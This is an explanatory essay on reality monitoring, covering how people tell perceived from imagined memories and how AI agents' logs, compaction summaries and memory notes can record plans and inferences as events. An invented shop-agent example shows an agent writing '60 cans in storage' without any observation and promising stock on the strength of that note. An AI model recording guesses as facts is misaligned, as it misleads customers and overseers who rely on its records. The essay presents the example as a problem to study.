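# Reality monitoring in people and AI agents: how inferences and plans come to be recorded as events

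## What reality monitoring is, and how an agent keeps its records

Reality monitoring is the judgement of whether a memory comes from something a person perceived or from their own thoughts and imagination. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term in 1981, in work on how people distinguish these two kinds of memory and why they sometimes confuse them. A similar question now arises about AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop to carry out long tasks. An agent keeps a written record of its work, and it can record a plan or a guess in the same words as an event. Anyone who reads the record later, including the agent itself, has to work out which lines report something that happened.

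The usual everyday example is locking the front door. Brandt, Bergström and colleagues (2014), in *Did I turn off the gas?*, describe someone in the car on the way to work who cannot remember whether they locked the door or only thought about it. Thinking about locking it leaves a memory too. People have the same doubt about the gas stove at bedtime and about their daily pill. Brandt and colleagues suggest that forgetting whether one has already taken a pill may be a common reason people don't take medication as prescribed.

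Source monitoring is the wider judgement of where any memory or statement came from. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who remembers reading about an invasion of space aliens and has to decide whether the story was in a tabloid or a news magazine. Both possible sources are external, so the person doesn't have to decide whether they imagined the story. Reality monitoring is the judgement of whether the origin was internal or external, and psychologists have treated it as a type of source monitoring since the early 1990s.

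A source misattribution occurs when someone assigns a memory to the wrong origin. A person may take something imagined for something real, or take another person's idea for their own. Psychologists call the second error cryptomnesia. In an interview in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), the psychologist Jon Simons says people have used cryptomnesia to explain famous accusations of plagiarism, including those against Helen Keller and George Harrison.

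The example of locking a door does not fit the definition perfectly. Some researchers keep a separate category, internal source monitoring, for telling apart two things that both came from oneself, such as a sentence one spoke aloud and a sentence one only said inwardly. Locking a door and meaning to lock it could belong there, since both come from the same person. But turning a key also produces a click and a feeling in the hand, which come from the world. Brandt and colleagues treat the problem as reality monitoring of actions, while allowing that traces of movement may make it a different experience from telling a seen picture from an imagined one. Their usage is more useful for agents, because the question there is nearly always whether anything outside the agent's own text supports a statement.

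### Memories carry no label of origin

The central claim of Johnson and her colleagues is that a memory does not come with a mark showing where it came from. In *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, Simons, Garrison and Johnson say that memories lack "propositional tags". A person has to infer a memory's origin from whatever comes to mind, such as sights, sounds, a place or traces of mental effort, by comparing it with what memories from different sources are usually like. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) give an example: someone whose memory of a news story has sound but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

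The absence of a label is a premise of the theory, and nobody has observed it directly. Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues (2023) still start from it in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring*, four decades after the first paper. If people always infer the origin of a memory, they reach right and wrong answers by the same process, which Johnson and Mitchell call a basic tenet of the framework. Someone who correctly remembers locking the door has also made an inference, in this case from good evidence.

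Most of these inferences are quick and go unnoticed. When a mistake would have serious consequences, people slow down and consider other evidence. Johnson and Mitchell describe a person who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town that week. External evidence can also help. Garrison and colleagues give the example of a train ticket, which might raise a person's confidence in a memory.

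Johnson came to reality monitoring through research on inference. In *Reality Monitoring*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, she recalls that she and John Bransford had been studying how listeners use general knowledge to fill out a story as they follow it. The work left her worried about what keeps people from drifting into fabrication if understanding adds so much. Her starting point is relevant to AI agents because many of the doubtful lines in an agent's record are reasonable conclusions that nobody checked.

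People also have to keep track of which planned acts they have already carried out, an ability that psychologists call output monitoring (Koriat and Ben Zur, 1988). The mind may cross off a plan as soon as the act is complete. That can't always work, since people have nagging thoughts about whether they locked the door, so they must often look for evidence afterwards. Koriat and Ben Zur imagine a secretary who has some business with a Mr. Jones. When she sees him, she can search her memory for signs that she has already dealt with it, or check whether the note about him is still on her memo pad. The pad is easier to check, but it is reliable only if she removes the note when she has dealt with the business and at no other time.

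An agent is roughly in the position of a secretary who has the pad and nothing else.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers make it an agent by giving it tools, which are programs it can call to do things like search a mailbox, run code or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request named a tool call. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This result is environment output, which is text that a tool or outside system returned rather than text the model wrote. The model then writes more text, which may include another tool call, and the process repeats until the task ends.

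The record of such a run mixes different kinds of material from the start. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, lists among the record's contents instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, tool outputs, notes to memory, intermediate claims, messages from other agents and final responses. In a worked example in the Claude Cookbook from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent handles customer support tickets. For each one it classifies the issue, searches a knowledge base, sets a priority, routes the ticket to a team, drafts a reply and marks the ticket complete. All of this goes into the history, so the model's own judgement about the issue, a search result from outside and a draft that no customer has yet received may be a few lines apart within a single ticket.

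A model's context window is the text it can read at one step, and its size is limited. The model carries nothing over from earlier steps except what the software puts back in the window, so a long run needs a way to choose what to keep. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes three methods, which developers can combine.

**Compaction** replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Amazon Web Services' *Compaction* describes the process for Claude models. When the input passes a set length, the software generates a summary, puts it in its own block and continues from there. On later requests, it drops every message before that block. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compaction starts by default when the history fills 90% of the window, according to the institute's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction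 overview* describes an option that lets developers keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable", so anyone who wants to audit the run needs to have kept the original history.

A summary meant to help an agent continue a task has to cover what remains to be done as well as what has happened. In an older default prompt, since deprecated, Anthropic told the model to include next steps, open questions and any promises to the user. That is sensible, but it puts intentions in the same short text as results, where careless wording can make one read as the other.

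**Tool-result clearing** deletes old environment output but keeps the record that the call took place. Anthropic recommends it for results that the agent can fetch again. After clearing, the context window may still show that the agent counted the stock on Monday, but not the number it found.

**A memory store** is a set of notes that the agent keeps outside the context window and retrieves later, sometimes in a different session. If the model has a memory tool, UK AISI's Inspect by default warns it to save what it needs to memory before compaction. The model may therefore write its most durable notes just before the evidence behind them leaves the context window, and a later step may have only the wording of those notes to rely on.

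### An invented example: 60 cans

Suppose an agent manages the stock of a small shop. On Tuesday its task list includes "order 60 cans", and it emails an order to the supplier. The mail tool returns a confirmation that the message was sent. The supplier usually delivers in two days, so the agent writes "60 cans, arriving Thursday" in its memory store. The supplier does not reply. On Thursday the agent reads that note and writes "60 cans in storage", although it has not counted the stock or received a delivery note. On Friday a customer asks for 50 cans, and the agent promises them because its notes list 60.

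The run contains a plan, an attempt and some inferences. It never contained an observation of the cans.

| | In the example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "Order 60 cans" on the task list | The agent was going to place an order |
| Attempt | The email to the supplier | The agent tried to place the order |
| Inference | "Arriving Thursday", and later "60 cans in storage" | Nothing beyond the evidence behind it, here a usual delivery time |
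| Observation | None of the cans; a stock count or a signed delivery note would be one | What was there when somebody, or some instrument, looked |

The mail tool's confirmation is environment output, but it establishes only that the message left, not whether the supplier read the order, had the cans or loaded the van. An attempt often returns a small observation like this, which an agent can easily treat as evidence of the larger outcome. Its records may change from "sent" to "ordered" to "coming", and by Thursday they may list the cans as on the shelf.

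The inference itself is reasonable. If the supplier nearly always delivers on time, "60 cans in storage" is probably true, and a shop would run badly if it never relied on such expectations. The problem is that the entry is worded as a count. A careful reader who saw "arriving Thursday" on Friday would recognize a forecast and want to know whether the delivery came, but "60 cans in storage" gives that reader no reason to ask. It is an unsupported entry, meaning a line that neither an environment output nor an earlier supported entry establishes. Such a line may be correct, but a reader can't tell from the record alone.

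Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an outcome from the evidence that supports it, and point out that a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. This distinction applies to Friday's promise. The agent promised 50 cans because of the note about storage, but the note is not evidence that the shop has them.

### Where an agent differs from a person

The person in the car has no label to consult and would have to drive home to be certain about the front door. The agent's software can have exact labels if it stores the history as typed blocks, with the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' results each marked as such. Anthropic's *Context editing* relies on these labels to let developers set the software to clear tool results or the model's thinking blocks independently. A short search of the full transcript of the shop agent's week would settle the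 matter, because there is no tool result about the storage room between Tuesday's email and Thursday's note.

So the problem of telling where information came from, which is built into human memory, is partly a record-keeping problem for agents. Two things have to go right, and neither happens automatically.

A statement's source label has to stay with it when the statement is copied elsewhere. In a transcript, however, the label belongs to the whole block. When compaction turns forty blocks into one summary, a count from a tool and a guess from the model can end up in the same paragraph under one label. A memory store can cause a worse problem. Suppose that the shop agent reads its notes through a tool, as many agents do. On Friday, "60 cans in storage" then comes back as a tool result, the same type of block in which a real stock count would arrive. The label correctly identifies the channel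 but is misleading about the origin, because the agent wrote the sentence itself. Searching the mailbox for "60 cans" would similarly return the agent's own order as environment output. Whoever reads the entry on Friday needs to know its provenance: who or what produced it, from which evidence, and when.

The model also has to use the label. A label in the context window is only more text or structure for the model to process, and the model's next sentence may not depend on it. Even if Thursday's transcript was complete and every block was correctly typed, the agent could still have written the same line.

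That possibility is a reason to be cautious about comparing agents with people. Someone who is wrong about the door has misjudged a memory, but an agent that wrongly writes "60 cans in storage" may just have produced the line that usually comes next in a stock log on delivery day. The two errors look alike in writing, and research on people can suggest where to look for them in agents, but only tests on agents can show what causes the agent's error.

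## How people judge whether they saw something or imagined it

Most psychologists who study this judgement work from a model that Johnson and Raye published in 1981. It describes what information people use, and how, when a memory isn't labelled as seen or imagined.

### The Johnson-Raye model

Johnson and Raye identified four kinds of content in the memories that both events and thoughts leave. The front door example can illustrate them.

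| Feature | In a memory about locking the door | More typical of |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | The click of the lock, the feel of the key | A perceived event |
| Place and time | Standing on the step, just after the rain started | A perceived event |
| Meaning | What the act was for and what else was going on | A perceived event |
| Cognitive operations | Traces of reminding oneself, or of picturing the key | One's own thought |

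These differences hold only on average. A routine act may leave very little behind, and a vivid daydream may leave a lot.

Garrison and colleagues describe two ways in which people might turn this content into a quick judgement. People may combine the features, giving some more weight than others, or they may match the memory against comparable memories from the past. The weighted version looks like this as a sum:

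E = aS + bC + cM − dO

S, C and M stand for the amounts of sensory detail, context (place and time) and meaning in the memory, and O for the amount of cognitive operations. The weights are a, b, c and d. If E is above a criterion k, the person concludes that they perceived the event, and otherwise that they imagined it.

The formula is only schematic, because psychologists have no common unit for the four features and the weights presumably vary with the person and the task, but it helps show how errors can arise. Suppose every weight is 1 and the criterion is 3. A real memory of turning the key might score 3 for sensory detail, 2 for context, 1 for meaning and 1 for cognitive operations, which is subtracted to give a total of 5. An imagined version that took effort to picture might score 1, 1, 1 and 3, for a total of 0. If it were as vivid as the real memory, its sensory score would rise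 to 3 and its total to 2, still below the criterion. But if it also came to mind without effort, its score for cognitive operations would fall to 0 and its total would be 5, the same as the real memory's. An imagined event can therefore be mistaken for a real one because it is rich in detail, because it took little effort to imagine, or because the person has set a low criterion.

The slower check against other knowledge can correct some of these errors. *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence* gives the example of someone who remembers a flying pig and concludes that they must have imagined it, since pigs can't fly. The check is much less useful when the imagined event could easily have happened, as is true of most things people plan or infer. The shop agent's line "60 cans in storage" would also pass a plausibility check, because anyone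 would have expected a delivery on Thursday.

In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended the model into the source monitoring framework, which applies the same reasoning to judgments about where any memory came from. Deciding which of two other people said something can be harder than recognising one's own words. In *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, Raye and Johnson (1980) had pairs of people take turns saying words while others listened, and the speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had said what. The listeners had to tell two outside voices apart without the memory traces that each speaker had from producing half of the words.

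The framework also puts more emphasis on the person judging. According to *Source Monitoring*, both the quick judgement and the slower check depend on the person's goals, biases and beliefs about their own memory. In the formula, the weights and the criterion can change while the memory stays the same. This makes the framework more realistic but harder to refute, because a change of criterion can explain many results after the fact. The most useful experiments therefore change a single feature and predict the direction of the errors.

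In 1988, Johnson and three colleagues used a questionnaire of 39 rating scales to test whether memories of real and imagined events differ outside the laboratory. People rated their memories of events from their own lives and of imagined events, such as dreams and fantasies. They gave the real events higher ratings for perceptual detail, for place and time, and for related memories that supported them, though the gap was smaller for childhood events. When asked how they knew that a recent event had happened, people tended to mention such details, whereas for imagined events they tended to reason from other knowledge. However, the participants already believed that one event was real and the other was not, and that belief may have influenced what they reported.

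### How psychologists score the judgement

In a typical test, people perceive some items, imagine others and later see both mixed with new ones. Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*, used a short version. Participants heard eight words and imagined hearing eight others. They then went through a list of 24 words, including eight new ones, and answered "imagined", "heard" or "new" for each. Suppose someone gives these answers to the old words:

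| | "Imagined" | "Heard" | "New" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 imagined words | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 heard words | 1 | 6 | 1 |

This person recognised seven words of each kind, since the answer "new" means that they had forgotten the word altogether. The usual score leaves the forgotten words out. Of the seven imagined words that the person recognised, they attributed five correctly, and of the seven heard words, six. The score is the average of the two proportions:

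(5/7 + 6/7) / 2 = 0.79

Someone who recognises every word but has no idea where any of them came from will score about 0.5 by guessing and exactly 0.5 by answering "heard" every time. A score of 0.62 is therefore not far above chance.

Comparing the two kinds of error shows whether the person leans in one direction. In the example, the person called 2 of 7 recognised imagined words "heard" (29%) and 1 of 7 recognised heard words "imagined" (14%). Psychologists call mistaking thoughts for perceptions more often than the reverse an externalization bias. Perret and colleagues instead calculate the bias as the share of wrong answers to imagined words that were "heard" rather than "new". This gives 2 out of 3 (67%), and the same calculation for heard words gives 1 out of 2 (50%).

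Measuring bias among errors separates it from overall accuracy, but the figure can then depend on two or three answers, and it is undefined for someone who made no errors. Garrison and colleagues excluded 12 of their 45 participants from one analysis for this reason. They found more externalization than the reverse among the other 33, and a comparison that included all 45 gave the same result.

People also claim to remember words that were new, and when asked whether they perceived or imagined them, they tend to choose whichever kind of item they remember less well. In experiments with words, people remembered imagined words better than perceived ones, and they tended to say they had perceived the new words they wrongly recognised. With pictures, they remembered perceived ones better and tended to say they had imagined the new ones. When experimenters changed the relative strength of the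 two kinds of memory, people's answers changed as this pattern predicts.

People who attribute a faint memory to an outside source may be reasoning that they would remember the item better if they had thought of it themselves. Garrison and colleagues call this the "it had to be you" effect. It fits the feature model a little awkwardly, because it suggests that under some conditions people infer a memory's origin from its overall strength, without needing to look at the kinds of detail in it.

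### Experiments that change one feature

The earliest evidence that vivid images cause confusion came from differences between people. In *Fact and fantasy*, Johnson, Taylor and Raye (1977) began to study how events that people generate themselves affect their estimates of how often outside events occurred. In a follow-up two years later, the more often people had imagined an object, the more often they thought they had seen its picture, and good imagers had more trouble than poor imagers telling the two apart. But good imagers may differ from poor ones in other ways, so the comparison can't show that vividness caused the confusion.

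In Johnson, Foley and Leach's *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (1988), each participant heard an assistant say 15 words and was told to imagine another 15 in a particular voice. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the assistant's voice, and a third in the voice of a second assistant, whom they had heard read a paragraph aloud. After chatting with the experimenter for about three minutes, each participant took an unexpected memory test that also included 30 new words.

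| Voice in which people imagined the words | Attribution score | Imagined words called "heard" | Heard words called "imagined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 0.89 | 12% | 7% |
| A second assistant's | 0.78 | 17% | 12% |
| The speaker's | 0.62 | 44% | 12% |

The percentages are shares of all the words of each kind, including forgotten ones. The groups did not differ reliably in how many words they recognised, so the result concerns where people thought the words came from, not whether they remembered them. People who had imagined the speaker's voice attributed more than half of the imagined words they recognised to the speaker. They mistook heard words for imagined ones no more often than the group who had imagined the second assistant.

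The second assistant's voice helps separate the effect of resemblance from the effect of sensory detail. Imagining another person's voice may produce more sensory detail than imagining one's own, and this alone might cause errors. But both groups who imagined someone else's voice should have produced about the same amount of detail, and their scores still differed (0.78 against 0.62). The resemblance between the imagined voice and the one people had really heard made the difference. The matching version handles this better than the weighted sum above, which counts only the amount of sensory detail.

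The groups had only seven to nine people each. In a second experiment, 15 women heard the assistant on tape, and each imagined some words in her own voice and some in the assistant's. The scores were 0.75 and 0.64, respectively. The gap was smaller but in the same direction, and it appeared within the same people, so the finding looks reasonably secure.

A study of taste found a similar result over a longer period. Kahan, Mohsen and colleagues (1999), in *Discriminating memories for actual and imagined taste experiences*, had blindfolded participants taste four common fruits and imagine the taste of four others, concentrating on either a few or many of each fruit's sensory qualities. A week later, participants saw twelve fruit names and said which fruits they had tasted, which they had imagined and which were new. Those who had concentrated on a few qualities were accurate about both the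 tasted and the imagined fruits. Those who had concentrated on many were accurate about the tasted fruits but tended to say that they had tasted the imagined ones too. With only four fruits of each kind, one mistake changes a participant's score for that kind by 25 percentage points, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

These experiments concern the sensory term of the formula. The last term, cognitive operations, leads to the less obvious prediction that the easier an image is to form, the more likely people are to mistake it later for something they saw. Some older comparisons had suggested this. People confuse their real dreams with perceived events more often than they do dreams they deliberately make up. In one study, people were about 95% accurate at telling seen from imagined drawings of common objects. In another, they were only 56% accurate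 with letters of the alphabet, which are easier to picture, but the two studies differed in many other ways.

Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988), in *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns*, varied how easy shapes were to imagine while using the same shapes throughout. They cut unfamiliar symmetrical shapes in half and asked people to imagine the missing half. When the left and right halves mirrored each other, people rated the task 1.86 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). When they turned the same shapes by 90 degrees, so that the top mirrored the bottom, the rating was 2.50.

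New participants then saw some shapes whole and some as halves. Half of the participants imagined the rest of each half-shape, and the others only rated how complex the half-shapes were. In a later test, everyone saw whole shapes and said whether each had appeared whole, had appeared as a half, or was new. For the shapes that were easy to complete, the people who had imagined the missing half were worse than the others at remembering which shapes had been whole. Imagining made no difference for the shapes that were harder to complete.

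The second result surprised Finke and colleagues, who had expected imagining to cause some confusion in both cases, but less in the harder one. Their explanation is that the effort of completing a difficult shape left traces in memory. These helped people remember that they had seen only half of the shape, which offset the confusion from the image. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. They also allow that people may have formed better images of the easy shapes, as well as forming them faster, in which case sensory detail would again partly explain the result.

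This experiment is probably the closest in this group to the problem of unchecked conclusions, because participants saw part of a shape and added what obviously belonged there. Finke and colleagues expect such mixtures of perception and imagination to be especially easy to mistake for pure perception, and they compare them with the inferences people draw from a story.

### When the evidence comes from other memories

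Misleading detail can come from other objects a person really saw, as well as from the imagined item itself. Henkel and Franklin (1998), in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found in three studies that people more often said they had seen an imagined object if they had seen something that looked like it or was related to it in meaning. For example, someone who imagined a lollipop might wrongly remember seeing one because they saw a magnifying glass, which has the same outline. People also made more errors when the imagined object resembled more of the objects they had seen.

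*Measuring memory for source* (1998), a critical comment, points out that Henkel and Franklin's main score depends on an important assumption and questions some of their other analyses. Scores that count only recognised items are hard to interpret if a manipulation also changes how often people recognise an item or how they guess, and resemblance could plausibly affect both.

Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that people were most likely to claim falsely that they had seen an event when they had actually heard it and had also pictured it. They made fewer false claims when they had only heard it, only pictured it, or imagined both the sight and the sound. The last comparison suggests that the real sound contributed something that an imagined one did not. Apparently, a true memory of one part of an event can make people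 more likely to believe they perceived a part they only imagined.

People made fewer of these errors when they considered where a memory might have come from or examined its features more carefully. The false memories also differed on average from the true ones in how people experienced them. People therefore had some of the evidence they needed to avoid a mistake, but did not always use it. This supports the distinction between quick and slower judgements, and it means that at least some errors come from how people judge a memory rather than from the memory itself.

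Garrison and colleagues tested whether speaking aloud affects how well people remember whether they perceived a word or supplied it themselves. Their 45 participants studied familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", either on a screen or through headphones. Sometimes the second word was missing and participants had to supply it. They then either said the pair aloud or only thought it. Participants identified the source of the second word more accurately after speaking than after thinking, and more accurately for pairs they had read than for pairs they had heard. The researchers had predicted the advantage for reading, since a word in inner speech resembles a heard word more than a printed one. They had made no prediction about speaking, because saying every word aloud might have made all the memories more alike. Speaking evidently helped people tell the memories apart, but the experiment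 does not show how.

The speed of these judgements also fits the idea that identifying a memory's origin takes extra work. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder (1994), in *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, used a signal to control when people had to answer. People could tell old items from new ones before they could tell seen items from imagined ones. They also identified the origin of imagined items sooner than the origin of seen items, which suggests that different kinds of evidence become available at different speeds. Someone who answers in a hurry may therefore recognise something without yet knowing whether they saw it or imagined it.

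### A threshold at the moment of perception

All of these experiments test people's judgments about the past. A person looking at something faint can also be unsure whether it is there. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses "reality testing" for perception and "reality monitoring" for memory. Other researchers call reality testing "perceptual reality monitoring."

In the best-known experiment on how people tell seeing from imagining, from 1910, Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint images of the same objects onto it. Nobody noticed that real images were being projected. One explanation is that people who intend to imagine something discount what they see if it matches what they meant to imagine.

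Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested this against two alternatives. In their models, X is the signal from the screen, V is the signal from imagination, α is a weight, and P is the strength of what the person seems to see. In every model, the person judges that something is really there if P exceeds a threshold, T.

| Hypothesis | Formula | If the imagined and real patterns match |
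|---|---|---|
| The signals stay separate | P = X | No change in "real" answers |
| Imagining suppresses the input | P = αX − V | Fewer "real" answers |
| The signals add up | P = V + αX | More "real" answers |

Under the adding model, a person has only one combined signal to report on, so someone who decides that the pattern is real should also describe their own imagery as more vivid.

Online participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined a striped pattern tilted to the left or right, and rated how vivid their imagery was from 1 to 5. On the last of ten trials, without warning, a real striped pattern gradually appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or the opposite way. The researchers then asked whether there had been a pattern on the screen. They asked each person only once, because people who know that a real pattern might appear start to look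 for it.

The final sample had 272 people. Among those whose imagined and real patterns matched, 41% said that the pattern was real, compared with 25% of the others. Within the matching group, people who said it was real rated their imagery at 3.12 on average, and those who said they had imagined it rated theirs at 2.16. Both results are what the adding model predicts and the opposite of what suppression predicts.

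People might have rated the surprising pattern on the screen instead of their imagery, so Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment in which no pattern ever appeared. They kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had reported one anyway, for a final sample of 339. Those who reported a pattern rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid than those who did not (2.80 against 2.29). Since there was no pattern to see, some participants had mistaken their own imagery for something on the screen.

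Some details weaken the case for the exact model, though not for the general idea. The researchers excluded 36 people from the first experiment for reporting a pattern with the wrong tilt. When the imagined and real patterns had different tilts, anyone who mistook the imagined one for real would have reported the wrong tilt and been excluded, whereas in the matching group the same mistake counted as a "real" answer. Some of the gap between 41% and 25% may therefore come from imagery alone, without any adding of signals. The model's settings are also unrealistic as they stand. Dijkstra and Fleming set the threshold at the average vividness of imagery, which implies that about half of people would report a pattern when the screen showed only noise, but only about one in eight did so in the experiment.

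A fixed threshold also doesn't fully explain differences between people. If the threshold were fixed, people with generally vivid imagery should say "real" more often. They did when there was no pattern. But in the matching group, people who wrongly dismissed the real pattern had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials than people who accepted it (2.48 against 2.11). Perhaps people used to vivid images need a stronger signal before they believe it. Dijkstra and Fleming think the threshold can move, and they suggest this as one reason for Perky's result. In 1910 hardly anyone would have expected a hidden projector, so people had little reason to think that what they saw was real. Dijkstra and Fleming also say her finding may have been a false positive from a small sample.

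The threshold model does not explain the errors in the memory experiments. The experimenter asked some participants to imagine a word in Kathy's voice. Having just heard this instruction, presumably few of them thought at the time that Kathy had spoken, but they lost track of this within minutes. The model also includes only strength, not the effort of imagining. Dijkstra and Fleming argue that people rarely mistake even involuntary images for reality, so they may not need to detect an intention to imagine. The source monitoring framework, as Lavallé and colleagues describe it, uses both sensory signals and signs of mental control. The half-shape experiment is a reason to keep signs of mental control as evidence, at least for memory.

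Brain imaging offers a possible link between the two problems. In a 2025 follow-up, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra and others scanned people doing a similar task. The combined strength of activity from seeing and imagining in the fusiform gyrus, an area on the underside of the brain, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, even when they had only imagined it. Scientific American reports that people again found their imagery more vivid when a matching pattern was present. The commentary *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes these signals as ones that higher brain regions monitor. Memory research has more often pointed to the front of the brain. Among 35 patients with schizophrenia and daily hallucinations, Perret and colleagues found better attribution scores in those with a longer right paracingulate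 sulcus, a groove in the frontal lobe (a correlation of 0.43). Other experiments have scanned people while they imagined pictures and then tested their memory. One associated activity in the fusiform gyrus with later false memories of having seen a picture, but another found different areas. A strong mental image may therefore be both more convincing at the time and easier to misremember as something seen, although these studies are correlational and do not agree well enough to settle it.

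## How imagining an event raises belief that it happened

The experiments described so far tested memories that were minutes or days old, but imagining an event can also change what people believe about the distant past. Someone who imagines an event may become more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call imagination inflation. They began to study it in childhood memories in the 1990s, when some therapists used imagination to search for lost memories of abuse and critics feared that this could create false ones.

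### Childhood events, rated twice

Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman published the first experiment of this kind in 1996. They gave 38 college students a list of childhood events, such as breaking a window with one's hand, and asked them to rate how confident they were that each had happened to them, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Two weeks later the students imagined some of the events but not others, which served as controls, and then rated the events again.

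Brewin and Andrews (2016) report in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* that, among events the students had first rated between 1 and 4, ratings rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of the control events. The difference is nine percentage points, and ratings for most imagined events did not rise.

These percentages count a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 8. Large jumps to 8 were rare, occurring for six of 112 imagined events and two of 119 control events. Each student also rated several events, so the ratings were not independent, and standard statistical tests don't apply to the pooled percentages.

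### The regression dispute

Ratings rose for a quarter of the control events, which nobody had asked the students to imagine. In 2001, Pezdek and Eddy argued that regression toward the mean caused these increases and could explain the whole effect. If ratings vary partly by chance, the ones that researchers select for being low will tend to be higher the next time.

Suppose a student is asked how likely it is that each of 40 events happened. Her settled opinion is a 4 for every event, but on any given day she is equally likely to rate an event 3 or 5. On the first day she rates about 20 of them 3, and the researchers select those 20 because they look unlikely. Two weeks later she rates about half of the selected events 3 and the rest 5. Their average has risen from 3 to about 4, and about half of them have risen while none has fallen, yet her opinion hasn't changed. The events she first rated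 5 fall to an average of about 4 for the same reason.

Now suppose that she imagines ten of the 20 low-rated events before the second rating, and that imagining really does add half a point.

| Events | First average | Second average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated low, then imagined | 3 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Rated low, not imagined | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Rated high, not imagined | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Measuring only the imagined events would give an effect of 1.5 points, three times the real effect of imagining. Subtracting the change in the low-rated control events gives the correct figure of half a point. This works only if the control events start with equally low ratings and those ratings vary by chance to the same extent, so researchers need to assign events to the two conditions without favouring either.

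Pezdek and Eddy repeated the experiment, with some changes, on 43 students and 32 older adults. Low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not people had imagined the events. Among events that started with low ratings, the average rise was 1.13 points for those people had imagined and 0.68 for the others. Imagining can't have caused the 0.68-point rise. It may have caused the extra 0.45 points for imagined events, but that difference was not statistically significant, and Pezdek and Eddy concluded that imagination inflation was a statistical artifact.

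In a reply published alongside the article, Garry and several colleagues disputed all four predictions that Pezdek and Eddy had used to tell a real effect from regression, and they counted the new results as further support for imagination inflation. The percentages resembled the original ones, with ratings rising for 39% of the low-rated events that were imagined and 25% of those that were not. Regression explains why ratings of control events rise, but not why ratings of imagined events rise more. A nonsignificant difference among 75 people is also weak evidence that imagining has no effect.

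Heaps and Nash repeated the experiment with 55 students in 1999. Ratings rose by 0.44 for imagined events and 0.18 for control events. The difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction and so needs weaker evidence to reach significance.

By 2016 the evidence as a whole favoured a real but small effect. Brewin and Andrews found a valid test of average ratings for 17 sets of data, and 11 of these showed significant imagination inflation. They also checked the control events in nine of the sets with a significant effect. Regression to the mean should have raised the ratings of those events, but the ratings rose in only five sets and fell in four, so Brewin and Andrews think it unlikely that regression contributed much. Their check is somewhat biased towards imagining as the explanation, because a study was more likely to reach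 significance if ratings of its control events happened not to rise. Still, ratings rose more for imagined events than for control events in the great majority of comparisons, including many that were not significant on their own, and regression would not produce that pattern.

The effect is usually small. In 13 of the 14 data sets with average ratings from before and after, imagining raised the average by one point or less, and it stayed in the lower half of the scale. The exception was a study by Sharman and Barnier, in which ratings rose from about 2 to 5.5 for imagined events and to about 4 for control events. The study used vaguer and more ordinary events, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason, and Brewin and Andrews suspect that the exercise reminded people of gifts they had actually given.

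The recovery of true memories could also explain part of the effect in other studies, as Garry and colleagues recognised in 1996. Mazzoni and Memon tested this by asking people to imagine an event that could not have happened to them, having a skin sample taken from a little finger. The procedure was not used in the country where the participants lived. Belief that it had happened still rose, but by less than half a point. The result is hard to interpret because the statistical analysis combined this event with a real procedure, the extraction of a milk tooth, and because ratings fell among people who had not imagined the events.

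### Actions in the laboratory

Goff and Roediger, in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), replaced childhood events with actions that people did or did not perform during the experiment. In the first session, people heard short statements such as "Break the toothpick". In some conditions they also performed the action or imagined performing it. In a second session, ten minutes to two weeks later, they imagined performing some actions from the first session and some new ones, each one, three or five times. In the final test, they had to pick out the statements from the first session and say whether they had performed each action, imagined it or only heard it.

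The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they falsely claimed to have performed it in the first. They made this mistake both about actions they had only heard described in the first session and about actions that had not come up in it at all. In the latter case, they misremembered both which session the action belonged to and whether they had performed it or only imagined it.

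Neither of the earlier objections applies here. The experimenters did not select the actions for their low ratings, so regression to the mean was not a concern. They also knew what each person had done. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, describe this method as an answer to the worry that imagining brings back true memories.

Repetition has had less effect on beliefs about childhood. Bays and colleagues ran two studies in which people imagined some events once, some five times and some not at all, and neither showed significant imagination inflation. The error may be easier to make in the laboratory, where people have recently performed a series of similar small actions in the same place, so an imagined action resembles many real ones.

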